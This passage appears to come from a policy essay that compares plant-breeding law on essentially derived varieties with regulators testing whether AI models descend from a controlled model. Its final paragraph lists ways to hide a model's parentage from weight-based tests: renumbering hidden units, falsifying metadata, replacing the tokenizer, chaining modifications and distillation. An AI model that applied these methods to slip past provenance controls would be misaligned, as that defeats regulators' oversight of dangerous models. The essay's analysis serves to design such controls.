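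The reply is that the government already judged the danger when it put the original model under control, so the test only has to establish whether a later model comes from it. This argument works well for exact copies and lightly fine-tuned models, which probably keep most of the original's abilities. It is less convincing for a small model cut down from a large one, or for a model that has lost the dangerous ability.

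Plant law would deal with such cases through essential characteristics. The High Court held that Tang Gold was not an EDV because it had lost two of Nadorcott's essential characteristics. A regulator could similarly lift controls on a descendant if evaluators found that it had lost the capability that justified them. But a mandarin grower cannot easily restore fertile pollen, whereas the holder of a model might restore a lost capability with a little further training. Evaluators would have to try to restore it before the regulator lifted the controls.

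### Where the comparison with plants is weakest

Missing a few EDVs costs breeders only royalties, but a state that misses one derivative of a dangerous model may have no chance to correct the mistake. The state therefore has reason to set a lower cutoff for screening than breeders would. In the example, the authority makes about six inquiries for every derivative it finds, so screening is worthwhile if finding a derivative is worth more than six times the cost of an inquiry. That is plausible for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but much less so for one that breaches a licence. The danger of missing a derivative is not a reason to treat developers who turn out to be innocent more harshly.

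A breeder can buy a rival's seed and send it to a laboratory, but outsiders often cannot obtain a model's weights. Zhu and colleagues could confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 because they had both sets of weights. For an unreleased model, an authority would need the legal power to inspect the weights, which it would not have over a developer in an uncooperative country. The authority could still compare the models' outputs, but it would make more errors.

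The controlled weights are usually secret too, so each laboratory that holds a reference copy increases the risk of theft. Breeders do not have this problem with stored seed of a variety already on the market. The original developer could run the comparison on its own secure computers, but it may have a commercial interest in the result. An independent examiner working at the developer's site, with no permission to copy either model, would reduce the risks of theft and bias.

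A regulator could set a cutoff for common origin with more confidence than maize breeders could set theirs. Varieties of one crop share ancestry that complicates the comparison, while models trained from independent random starts do not. This advantage disappears among models with a common base.

Plant experience helps least with concealment. A breeder who wants to fall below a maize similarity cutoff has to change the plant's DNA, grow the result and still have something farmers will buy. The holder of a model can renumber its hidden units in minutes without affecting its performance. Cisco also lists falsifying metadata, replacing the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) and chaining small modifications as ways to hide a model's parent. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test still detected a relationship after they retrained entire layers from scratch, but a patient holder can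 distil the model into new weights that retain little evidence a weight test could detect.
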